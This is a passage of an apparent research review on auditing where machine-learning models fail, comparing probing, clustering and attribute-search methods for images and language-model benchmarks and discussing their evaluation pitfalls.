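Lee and colleagues conclude that the controls had much weaker or opposite effects, which is true for DeepSeek and Llama when the aim was to lower the prediction. In Qwen, random heads lowered it nearly three times as much as the selected ones. When the aim was to raise the prediction, the selected heads slightly lowered Qwen's and barely changed Llama's. In DeepSeek, norm-matched heads moved it more than twice as far as the selected heads. The evidence that particular heads handle difficulty is therefore weak, especially for Qwen, where the original pattern looked clearest.

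Changing the selected heads affected behaviour, but the effect didn't track the probe's predictions. The attempt to raise predicted difficulty in Llama made its answers 267 tokens longer on average, even though the probe's prediction moved by only 0.003. The heads evidently influence how much Llama writes in some way the probe doesn't measure.

An auditor can use a probe to predict failures even if the model does not use the direction that the probe reads, as long as the predictions hold up on new tasks. But these predictions do not necessarily explain the failures. If the probe predicts low difficulty for a problem that the model got wrong, this does not show that the model put in too little effort because it underestimated the problem.

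## Image classifiers: clusters tested against annotated attributes

A probe can show that a representation contains information about failures, but a clustering audit works only if the clusters isolate those failures. Researchers can test this directly on image datasets, many of which have labels for visible features such as hair colour or background. They can train a classifier that fails on a labelled group, hide the labels, and check whether a clustering method finds the group.

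### Hidden subgroups

The problem drew attention in medical imaging, where some classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors insert as treatment. These classifiers often missed collapsed lungs in patients who had no drain yet, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The records may not include whether an X-ray shows a drain, so an auditor can't always sort the X-rays that way. According to *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem "hidden stratification" in 2019. They also suggested that clustering could help experts who would otherwise have to read through a model's errors by hand.

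GEORGE, a method that Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020, compresses a trained classifier's representations of images and clusters them separately within each class. The clusters often matched recognisable subsets, such as birds on land and birds on water. However, Sohoni and colleagues mainly aimed to use the clusters to train a more robust classifier.

The Spotlight, the method of d’Eon and colleagues, searches for failures more directly. It looks for a region of the last hidden layer with a high average loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Each image gets a weight

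k = max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0)

where x is the image's embedding, μ is the centre of the region and τ determines how narrow it is. The software adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a chosen minimum (2% of the images for vision models). It then lowers the losses of the images it has found and searches again.

d'Eon and colleagues tried this on a gender classifier with FairFace, a set of about 100,000 faces labelled by perceived age, race and gender. The first five regions contained mostly side views, young children, shadowed or partly covered faces, black faces in poor lighting, and Asian faces. Sorting by the existing labels could have exposed the problems with age and race. But FairFace has no labels for pose or lighting, so that kind of sorting would have missed the side views and the shadows.

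### Domino and its error-aware clusters

Domino first embeds the images with a separate model, usually CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs to place images near matching captions. It then clusters the embeddings, taking the audited model's errors into account. Finally, it describes each cluster by subtracting the average embedding of the cluster's most common class from the cluster's own average embedding and choosing the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

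One simple way to include the errors is to add each image's loss to its embedding as one more number, and then cluster as usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other dimensions drown out the loss. A low-variance difficulty direction has the same problem. They instead fit a mixture model, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own typical labels and predictions. The fit of an image to a cluster is proportional to

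P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × P(true label | cluster)^γ × P(predicted label | cluster)^γ

The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose the model predicts "bird" for 90% of the images in one cluster and 10% of those in another. With γ = 1, a "bird" prediction favours the first cluster by a factor of 9. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Images with the same kind of error therefore tend to end up in the same cluster even if their embeddings differ somewhat. The software fits 25 clusters and reports those in which the predictions differ most from the true labels.

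To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each one, a trained model was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on a known slice of the data. They produced these weaknesses by making a subgroup rare in the training data, giving it wrong labels, or correlating the label with another feature so that the model would rely on that feature. Domino recovered the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

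Domino missed almost two thirds of the known slices, even though its clustering used the model's errors. In some of these cases, it may have found other real weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't label. To rule this out, Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated models whose errors were random outside the known slice. With photographs, an average of 57% of Domino's ten highest-ranked images belonged to the slice. This was 23 points higher than with random embeddings, but more than four in ten of the top images still came from outside the slice, even though there was no other weakness to find.

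For trained photograph classifiers, the audited model's own activations scored nearly 15 points lower than CLIP embeddings on the same measure. This is evidence against the idea that a model's activations will make its own failures prominent. The gap was much smaller for the slices based on correlations, which makes sense because a model that relies on a feature has to represent it.

These correlation slices, which make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, are also the least informative about clustering. On photographs, a baseline that sorted images by true and predicted label did better on these slices than Domino's mixture model. If a model has learned that blond hair means "woman", the men it misclassifies will mostly be blond, so a list of its errors is close to the slice.

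### PRIME and the search for attribute combinations

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024), in *PRIME*, reverse the usual order by naming the attributes first and looking for failures afterwards. A separate image-tagging model lists what it detects in each picture, such as "grass", "white" or "zoo". For each class, the software drops the rare tags and tries every combination of up to four of the rest. A combination S counts as a failure region if it meets three conditions:

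- At least s images of the class have all the tags in S.
- The accuracy on those images, A(S), is at least a points below the accuracy on the whole class.
- Every tag is necessary, meaning that if the software drops any tag t, the accuracy rises to at least A(S) + b.

The search on Living17, a set of 88,400 animal pictures in 17 classes, used s = 30 and a = 30. The required rise b was 10 points for pairs of tags, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four. The search took under five minutes and found 132 failure regions, of which 36 had a single tag and 96 needed a combination.

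One of them involves apes. The classifier was right on 86.23% of ape pictures overall, but on only 41.88% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". The drop of about 44 points is well above the threshold. Rezaei and colleagues then measured the accuracy for each combination on new pictures.

| Tags present | Accuracy on new ape pictures |
|---|---|
| Black | 73.21% |
| Hang | 70.09% |
| Branch | 69.23% |
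| Hang and branch | 56.33% |
| Hang and black | 56.25% |
| Branch and black | 54.67% |
| Hang, branch and black | 41.18% |

No single tag lowers the accuracy by more than about 17 points, so an auditor who checked one attribute at a time with the same threshold would flag none of them. Dropping any tag from the full set raises the accuracy by at least 13 points. The effect of the third tag is larger than the table shows, because the pictures tagged "hang" and "black", for example, include those also tagged "branch".

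A search this wide will also find some combinations by chance. With 100 tags there are about 4.1 million sets of up to four, and an accuracy of 42% measured on 30 pictures has a standard error of 9 points, so it is essential to test the regions on new pictures. About 86% of the Living17 failure regions still showed a drop of at least 25 points on new pictures. For an age classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, about 79% of the regions showed a drop of at least 20 points. Most of the regions are evidently real, although some of the drops shrank.

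A failure region's name can be misleading even when the drop in accuracy is real. The first version of *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) reports 35.29% accuracy on "white foxes in a zoo", compared with 81.96% on all foxes. The published version describes the same pictures as foxes in a zoo where the tagger detected some white object, which may not be the fox. An auditor who collected more pictures of white foxes because of the first description might have wasted the effort.

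Domino's descriptions were often worse than PRIME's. For the fox class, Domino's descriptions included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". PRIME's descriptions also matched their images better on three automatic measures. But these comparisons, like the ratings by Stringham and colleagues, reflect the quality of the text as well as the quality of the grouping.

### Shared attributes and distance

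Rezaei and colleagues also tested whether images that share attributes lie close together in CLIP's embedding space. They used CelebA faces, each labeled for 40 attributes, and compared the distance between two images that share at least a given number of attributes with the distance between two random images.

| Attributes shared | Average distance | Standard deviation | Chance of being farther apart than a random pair |
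|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 9.49 | 0.98 | 50% |
| At least 1 | 9.47 | 1.00 | 49% |
| At least 3 | 9.23 | 1.00 | 42% |
| At least 5 | 8.89 | 1.21 | 34% |
| At least 7 | 8.32 | 1.80 | 25% |

Images with at least five attributes in common were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that when a model fails on images that share a set of attributes, a clustering method can't find a group made up only of those images. Given these distances, a cluster containing those images would probably include others too, because each image would have many neighbours that lack the attributes.

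The embedding carries some information about the attributes, since the figure falls steadily as the number of shared attributes rises. If the embedding ignored them, the figure would stay at 50%. Clustering might still find the failure, because a cluster depends on where whole groups of images lie, and the averages of two groups can be clearly separate even when individual distances overlap a good deal. An impure cluster can also attract an auditor's attention if affected images make up a much larger share of it than of the whole dataset.

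The test also counts all shared attributes equally, whereas a real failure depends on particular ones. Two faces that share five attributes may differ in the one that affects the classifier's output. The distances come from CLIP, so the test doesn't measure the activations of an audited model. It does show that faces close together in CLIP's embedding do not reliably share several named attributes.

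A second test compared each image's nearest neighbours with the set of other images that had the most attributes in common, found by an exhaustive search through the labels. That set had many more attributes in common than the neighbours did, but this is much weaker evidence, because selecting for shared attributes gives the search an advantage over any embedding.

### People's conclusions from clusters

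A cluster is useful only if an auditor can look at it and correctly say where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the researchers did not plant any weaknesses in it.

Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and, for each group, wrote a description of where the model fails. Four groups came from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four from a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. PlaneSpot, like Domino, clusters embeddings together with information about errors. The students didn't know which method had produced each group.

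The researchers then tested each description by searching for up to 40 images that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to score.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
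|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over the random baseline was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Domino's result is good evidence that clustering can help an auditor find real weaknesses, including ones that nobody labelled in advance. But people who looked at a random set of errors still identified a real weakness about a third of the time, so a single correct description is weak evidence that the method used to select the images works.

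Descriptions that fitted more of a group's images were hardly more likely to be correct (the correlation was 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% across all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. For example, they can pick out the pictures of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. An auditor who saw this clear theme would wrongly conclude that the model often fails on such pictures.

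People also interpret the same images differently. The three students who saw each Domino or PlaneSpot group all agreed on its theme in only 25% of cases, and they gave three different themes in 30%. This makes it hard to judge a cluster by one person's description.

The study didn't include an attribute search such as PRIME, so its results don't show whether starting from attributes would have led people to more correct conclusions. But its check works for any method that produces a description and doesn't require a list of the right answers.

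### Clustering by cause of error

Newer methods change what the embedding represents. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) argue that the errors in a slice should have the same cause, which they define in terms of the training data. They use influence functions to estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if the model were retrained without a given training image. They then group test images together if the same training images raise or lower the loss on them.

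A full list of influences would have one entry for every training image. Wang and colleagues therefore compute a much shorter vector for each image, such that the dot product of two vectors approximates the influence of one image on the other. They then run ordinary k-means on these vectors. If only the model's last layer is considered, and with some further simplification, the similarity of two images is

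[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

where x and x′ are their last-layer representations, y and y′ are their true labels written as vectors of zeros and ones, and p and p′ are the predicted probabilities.

The first factor depends on the model's errors on the two images. Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image of the first class only a 10% chance of belonging to that class, so y − p = (0.9, −0.9). Pairing this image with another that has the same error gives a factor of 1.62. Pairing it with an image of the same class that the model gets right with 90% confidence gives only 0.18, and pairing it with an equally confident error in the opposite direction gives −1.62. K-means will therefore tend to separate different kinds of error without a setting like Domino's γ.

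Wang and colleagues report that this outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks, one of them based on Domino's. However, the second factor is still a dot product of representations, so among images with the same kind of error, the features with the largest variance will have the most effect on the grouping. A shared cause in the training data also may not be something a person can name.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses human-defined attributes as the embedding. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "water background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes each concept by hand to measure how strongly it affects the model's wrong answers, keeps the most influential concepts, and clusters the misclassified images by their scores on those concepts.

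Konforti and colleagues compared it with other methods on four datasets with two known slices each. The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked images in the best-matching group that belonged to the slice. These results are for audited models that learned the concepts before the classes. HiBug2 is another method that generates tags and searches their combinations.

| Dataset | k-means | Spotlight | GEORGE | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
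|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE, which clusters by named concepts, did best or nearly best on every dataset, while plain k-means did very badly. This comparison is weaker evidence for human-defined attributes than it appears, for two reasons. First, CB-SLICE clusters only the errors and has extra training terms that group similar mistakes, and k-means does neither. Second, the concept lists included the attributes that define the known slices. In Waterbirds, for example, the slices are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and the background is one of the concepts. CB-SLICE was therefore given the relevant attribute, while the other clustering methods had to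 recover it from an embedding.

Starting from attributes isn't enough by itself, since HiBug2 scored below Domino on three of the four datasets. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a perfect 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, where Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72 for three models. Small differences in such tables are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

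### Circular scoring

The advantage that the concept list gave CB-SLICE is part of a wider problem, which is that most of these benchmarks define the right answer as a group that people labelled in advance. A clustering method that finds a different but real weakness gets no credit for it. The finding that clusters miss failures that human-defined attributes reveal is therefore partly true by construction.

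Clusters can also reveal real weaknesses that the labels don't cover. On MNIST-Sum, where the model adds two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found a group in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2, an error that neither of the benchmark's two known slices covers. Konforti and colleagues could assess such groups only by looking at examples, because the benchmark had no labels for scoring them.

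In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Zou and colleagues make the same objection to scoring by labels and propose a measure of coherence that doesn't need them. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding from a separate model. A group's compactness is the number of these neighbours that are also in the group, averaged over the group's images. If each image has ten linked neighbours and an average of six are in the group, the compactness is 6.

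MCSD searches for a group of limited size with both high loss and high compactness. It naturally scores well on the measure it optimises, but it also did better than Domino on labelled slices. On a public version of Domino's benchmark with 886 settings, between 47% and 61% of MCSD's ten highest-ranked images belonged to the known slice, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. Part of the weakness of earlier clustering methods may therefore come from how they form groups rather than from the embedding.

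MCSD also found groups that the labels would not have suggested. For a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, it picked out women without blond hair in old-fashioned photographs, although none of CelebA's 40 attributes describes the style of a photograph. The classifier's accuracy was 75.7% on this group, compared with 98.2% on everyone without blond hair. This doesn't establish that the classifier is less accurate on old-fashioned photographs in general, because MCSD selects for high loss and could have left out the ones that the classifier got right.

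Scoring by labels favours attributes, but scoring by compactness is biased towards clusters because it assumes that images which belong together are neighbours in the embedding. A group that people would recognise at once gets a low score if the embedding scatters it. Yu and colleagues point out that compactness ranked four methods in almost the same order as the labels did, but four methods are too few to show that the two measures agree in general.

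GH-ESD removes unlabelled weaknesses from its benchmark. Three researchers studied the errors of several object detectors and a segmentation model, and wrote 42 descriptions of failures. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching the errors to the descriptions. For every object that matched none of the descriptions, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer, so a method can't lose points for finding a real weakness that nobody had described. But the benchmark then contains only failures that experts noticed and could put into words, which are the ones that a search through human descriptions is most likely to find.

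The check that Johnson and colleagues used avoids most of these problems. Each method describes a group in words, and the researcher measures the model's accuracy on new images that fit the description. The tests of PRIME's regions on new images work the same way. This check treats clusters and attributes equally and counts unexpected weaknesses. But it can't count a weakness that nobody can describe, and it doesn't show how many weaknesses a method missed.

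### Failures that attribute lists miss

An attribute search can only find failures that can be described with the attributes on its list. d'Eon and colleagues make this argument for their method. In a dataset otherwise in English, the method found a group of Spanish texts that a language model handled badly. An auditor who expected only English would have had no reason to label the language.

With automatic tagging, nobody has to think of the tags in advance, but Zhang and colleagues argue that tags also miss relations. A detector may fail on a bicycle when a person partly hides it, but the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" also apply to a picture in which the bicycle hides the person. Another detector may mistake a dumpster for a truck because the two look alike, and no simple combination of tags expresses that resemblance.

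Longer lists also produce more combinations than an auditor can read. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, HiBug2 reported 3,666 groups, of which 183 had one tag, 713 had two and 2,770 had three. By a loose standard, only 36% related to any known failure, so an auditor would have to discard more than 2,300. PRIME's requirement that every tag be necessary removes much of the redundancy, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations to search.

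GH-ESD replaces the tags with sentences. A language model proposes descriptions of possible failures, some from general knowledge of the task and some from captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description, and GH-ESD keeps a description if the error rate rises with the score. For example, it rejected "very distant cars" because the detectors' errors did not rise consistently with the score. It kept 102 descriptions, 74% of which related to a known failure. Together they covered 90% of the known failures, compared with 71% for HiBug2. The language model that judged these matches had also helped write the descriptions, which may have biased its judgements in their favour.

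GH-ESD also led, by a smaller margin, on a measure that doesn't depend on this judge. On average, 73% of its ten highest-ranked objects belonged to the known failure, compared with 63% for HiBug2 and 28% for FACTS, a method that clusters embeddings. HiBug2's tags did much better than FACTS's clusters, even on failures chosen partly because tags describe them poorly. However, FACTS was at a disadvantage because it was designed for whole images, so Zhang and colleagues had to mark an entire image as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong.

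The descriptions based on general knowledge scored 62% on their own, almost as high as HiBug2, while those based on the images scored only 21%. A language model's guesses about what makes detection hard were more useful here than patterns drawn from the data. This may be partly because experts wrote the benchmark's failures, and a language model is likely to guess what experts would think of.

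## Language models: recovering failure patterns from benchmark records

Many language-model benchmarks come with human-assigned labels, such as the subject of each question or the school standard it tests. An auditor can use these labels to find a model's weak spots, then hide the labels and see whether an automatic method finds the same weak spots from the questions and the model's results. Stringham and colleagues ran this test on two methods that cluster embeddings and two that prompt a language model to read the errors. The simpler prompting method did best overall, but one clustering method did better than the other prompting method.

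### The known failures

Stringham and colleagues counted a label as a known failure if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer for every two right ones.

Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had the most MathCAMPS standards reaching this threshold, with seven each. The researchers excluded one standard with 0% accuracy as an outlier, although it would have been the clearest failure. In the health part of MMLU, two subjects exceeded the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 36.7% of its errors in that part. In the mathematics part, all five subjects exceeded it, so a method could score well there by listing the subjects, without finding where the errors were.

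### Four methods for finding them

The simplest method, Direct, gives GPT-4o all the questions the audited model got wrong and asks what they have in common. The second prompting method, D5, shows GPT-4o wrong and right answers, asks how they differ, and checks each proposed difference against samples from both groups.

IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for regions of an embedding space where the model makes many errors. GPT-4o describes each region and revises the description using counterexamples, which are tasks that resemble the description but lie outside the region. Mapper Graphs groups tasks whose embeddings are close together and have similar lengths. It links overlapping groups and merges linked groups as long as merging raises the product of their error ratio and coverage (their share of all errors). GPT-4o then describes the merged groups. The audited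 models were closed, so both clustering methods had to use embeddings from a separate model.

Another language model, o3-mini, scored each method by comparing the method's descriptions with the label of each known failure. It rated each match from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and the method's score is the average of the best match for each known failure. The researchers read the descriptions and found that those rated 4 were usually detailed enough to teach to users, while those rated 3 often left out something important. A human judge who rated the Direct descriptions differed from o3-mini by 0.051 points on average.

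The table shows the scores when the methods saw only the questions. The number of known failures is in brackets.

| Audited model and data | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
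| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Across the six rows where every method has a score, Direct averages 3.7, Mapper Graphs 3.2, D5 3.0 and IntegrAI 2.9. IntegrAI's best score in any version of the test was 3.25. This is good evidence that IntegrAI describes these failures poorly, but not that clustering methods in general do, because Mapper Graphs had the highest single score in the experiment.

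That high score came from the MMLU mathematics questions, where listing the subjects was enough. Mapper Graphs scored only 1.67 on the health questions, where it had to pick out the two subjects with high error rates. Embeddings that group questions by subject would produce this pattern, but two known failures are too few to confirm this explanation.

IntegrAI's settings may have put it at a disadvantage. They required each region to hold at least 3% of the data, which would be 147 of the 4,900 MathCAMPS problems. The average standard has only 100 problems. If the software enforced this limit strictly, IntegrAI could not have returned a region made up of just one average-sized standard, however good the embedding was.

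The differences between methods are also less certain than you might assume from scores given to two decimal places. The researchers repeated o3-mini's scoring three times, but this measures only the noise in the scoring. A second run of a method might produce quite different descriptions.

### Descriptions of difficulty

The known failures in this test are topics and skills, so a description such as "problems that take many steps" could not match any of them well, even if it were accurate. The Direct prompt also told GPT-4o to avoid vague words such as "complex".

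This affected the results when Stringham and colleagues gave the methods the audited model's reasoning as well as the questions. Some scores rose, but where scores fell, the descriptions tended to mention the complexity of the problems or the number of steps instead of mathematical concepts. Such descriptions counted against a method, even though the model may really have failed on problems with many steps. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether clusters recover weak topics and skills, but very little evidence about whether they hide difficulty.

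GPT-3.5-turbo and the Claude 3 family are also several generations behind current models, which presumably make far fewer errors on school mathematics and might have different failure patterns. A newer model in place of GPT-4o might write better descriptions for all four methods.

### Teaching people the patterns

An imperfect description can still be useful. Mozannar and colleagues had taught people IntegrAI's descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses on MMLU, but people working with the model did not answer more questions correctly afterwards. Stringham and colleagues suspected that the number of correct answers was the wrong measure, because someone who knows the model will probably fail may still be unable to answer the question alone.

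They therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. Participants could answer yes, no or uncertain. The participants then studied the same descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people became more accurate, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). However, the study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice.

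The descriptions also misled people about some subjects. Participants' accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, though it rose from 13% to 87% on general facts. According to the descriptions, the model did well on sociology, and participants seem to have applied this to moral scenarios. They predicted failure on these questions 16 times before the teaching and only 3 times afterwards. An accurate description of a failure region can therefore still cause mistakes if people can't tell which tasks belong to the region.

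### Embedding the error

If a text embedder groups tasks by topic, an auditor can embed something other than the task. Some auditors instead use features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activations using a few active features. The methods below don't need access to activations.

*ProbeLLM* embeds each question together with GPT-5.2's description of how the audited model's answer differs from the correct one. An algebra problem and a physics problem that the model got wrong by losing a minus sign should then be closer together than if only the questions were embedded.

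The approach is plausible, but the main experiments don't isolate its effect because the software also writes its own test questions, switching between new topics and close variations of earlier questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failures on existing benchmarks formed 2 clusters averaging 114 tasks, while failures on the new questions formed 11 clusters averaging about 14. Since the questions changed too, this comparison doesn't show whether adding the error to the embedding made the clusters finer. Close variations of a question also tend to produce small, tight clusters whatever the embedding contains.

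For the five audited models in one comparison, HDBSCAN left between 31.7% and 50.5% of failures outside every cluster, labeling them as noise. The method also relies on the model's errors to place tasks in clusters, so it can explain past failures but can't cluster a new task before the model answers it.

### Embedding the skill

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, embed a description of the skill that each task requires. Their method has four steps:

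1. A language model writes a short description of the skill for each task, leaving out the task's specific content.
2. A text embedder turns each description into a vector.
3. K-means splits the tasks into clusters, then splits each cluster again, and continues until every task has its own branch. At each split, the software tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best separation.
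4. A language model names each branch by summarising the skills below it.

In terms of the earlier worked example, the first step removes much of the variation in wording and format before the software measures distances. Differences in skill should then make up a larger share of the variation that remains. But the step could also remove differences in difficulty. If an easy and a hard problem about triangles both become "applying the properties of triangles", no later step can separate them.

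The resulting tree can show differences in performance that an overall score averages out. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems that involved calculating combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

To find weaknesses, the software compares the model's accuracy on each branch with a threshold that the auditor sets. A binomial test checks whether the accuracy is below the threshold by more than chance would explain. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model solves 16 of the 40 problems in a branch. The probability of a result that low by chance is less than 1%. If the model solves 4 of 10, its accuracy is the same but the probability is about 17%, so the software would not flag the branch.

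A branch must also pass the test in all of its sufficiently large sub-branches, or the software looks further down the tree. This prevents it from reporting "algebra" as a weakness when the model fails at abstract algebra but does well at basic operations. However, the software tests many branches without correcting for the number of tests, so some flagged branches will be false alarms.

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two methods that rely more heavily on prompting. TextDiff gives a language model samples of failures and successes and has it suggest possible weaknesses. QualEval has a language model list skills, then assigns the tasks to them. In one test, a language model found new tasks that matched each weakness description, and the researchers measured the audited model's accuracy on them. Accuracy was consistently lower on the tasks found using EvalTree's descriptions than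 on those found using the other methods' descriptions. As in the check by Johnson and colleagues on images, a method can score well by finding any real weakness, even one nobody had labelled in advance.

In a second test, the researchers simulated a model with ten weaknesses they had chosen. EvalTree recovered these better than the other two methods for most lengths of the weakness list. This test is weaker evidence because all ten weaknesses were skills that someone could describe in a phrase, which is what EvalTree looks for.

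The third test measured whether the descriptions were useful for training. A language model wrote new training problems, aimed either at the weaknesses a method had found or at mathematics in general. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found improved its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the general problems. To identify 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree in language-model use, and QualEval about 8 times as much.

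These results are compatible with those of Stringham and colleagues, even though the best method overall in that study was a prompting method. TextDiff works much like D5, since both contrast failures with successes, and D5 did worse than Direct in nearly every comparison. Zeng and colleagues did not test EvalTree against a method like Direct, which reads all the failures at once. Both studies suggest that how a method clusters or prompts matters more than which of the two it uses.

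EvalTree builds its tree from the tasks alone, so every model gets the same tree. If a model's failures are spread evenly across the skills, every branch will have a similar error rate and the method will find nothing. That would happen in the 1,000-problem example at the start, unless the language model described the skills needed for the harder problems differently from those needed for the easier ones.

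### Embedding the pass/fail record

Saban clusters tasks mainly by their behavioural signatures, which here record the results of 18 models. The tasks come from six benchmarks, and at least one of four leading models had failed each of them. The vector for each task combines a text embedding with the behavioural signature:

combined vector = [α × text embedding, (1 − α) × behavioural signature]

Both parts have length 1 before weighting. The squared distance between two tasks is α² times the squared text distance plus (1 − α)² times the squared distance between their signatures. Saban chose α = 0.1, which gives weights of 0.01 and 0.81. A difference in behaviour therefore counts 81 times as much as an equal difference in text.

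| α | Clusters | Silhouette score | Clusters that span several benchmarks | Tasks left as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (behaviour only) | 16 | 0.21 | 81.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 25 | 0.119 | 86.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.28 | 78.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.15 | 66.7% | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.08 | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 0.09 | 40.0% | 45.2% |

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each task, let a be its average distance to the other tasks in its cluster and b its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other cluster. The task's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the silhouette score is the average over all tasks. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.119 means the clusters overlap a good deal.

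Saban reports choosing α by silhouette score, but the chosen setting ranks only fourth out of six. Saban's treatment of missing results did even worse, with the lowest silhouette score of the five compared. More than half of the pass/fail entries were missing, mostly because twelve of the models lacked results on three of the benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. The other four treatments, including the one that left the gaps unfilled, scored between 0.56 and 0.78.

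A higher silhouette score would not necessarily have meant better clusters. If every missing result becomes a zero, tasks from the same benchmark will look alike because the same models never attempted them. That would produce well-separated clusters that don't reflect failures. The chosen setting, α = 0.1, may well be reasonable, but the silhouette scores don't justify it, let alone establish that it is optimal.

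The general contrast between text and behaviour does not depend on that choice. Clustering on behaviour alone gives about twice the share of clusters that span several benchmarks as clustering on text alone, and less than half the share of noise. Behavioural signatures therefore group tasks that a text embedder would separate, such as school mathematics and science questions that the same models fail.

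These groups can be hard to describe. For an earlier set of 15 clusters, a second language model judged whether sampled tasks fitted their cluster's label. It found that 93.3% of the tasks in arithmetic clusters did, but only 54.7% overall and 30.0% in the parts of the largest cluster. The auditor may therefore know that a group of tasks has a high error rate without being able to say what the tasks have in common.

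### Clusters that reveal grading problems

Some of these clusters may reflect faulty grading. According to Saban's counts, all four leading models failed 356 of the 500 MMLU questions and 453 of the 500 MBPP programming tasks. This is implausible, since much older models answered most MMLU questions correctly. In a cluster on business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while the far older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. Scoring errors are a more likely explanation for a gap this large than the selection of tasks that leading models fail, though that selection would produce some gap in the same direction.

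Grading errors affect every kind of audit, but they matter especially here because each task's pass/fail record is its embedding. If a scoring program rejects correct answers in a certain format, the affected tasks will have similar records and form a cluster that reflects the scoring program's error.

This can be useful if the auditor reads the answers. In a separate set of simulated attacks on AI agents, Saban found a group in which a language-model judge marked 73% to 100% of the attacks as successful. None of the agents in that group had run a network command. They had only described the harmful script, and the judge wrongly counted this as running it.

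EvalTree exposed a similar problem in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In one branch of the tree, about sensitive communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues found many toxic requests there, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. An auditor should therefore check the grading before calling a high error rate or a low ranking in a cluster a weakness.

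### Predicting a new model's weaknesses

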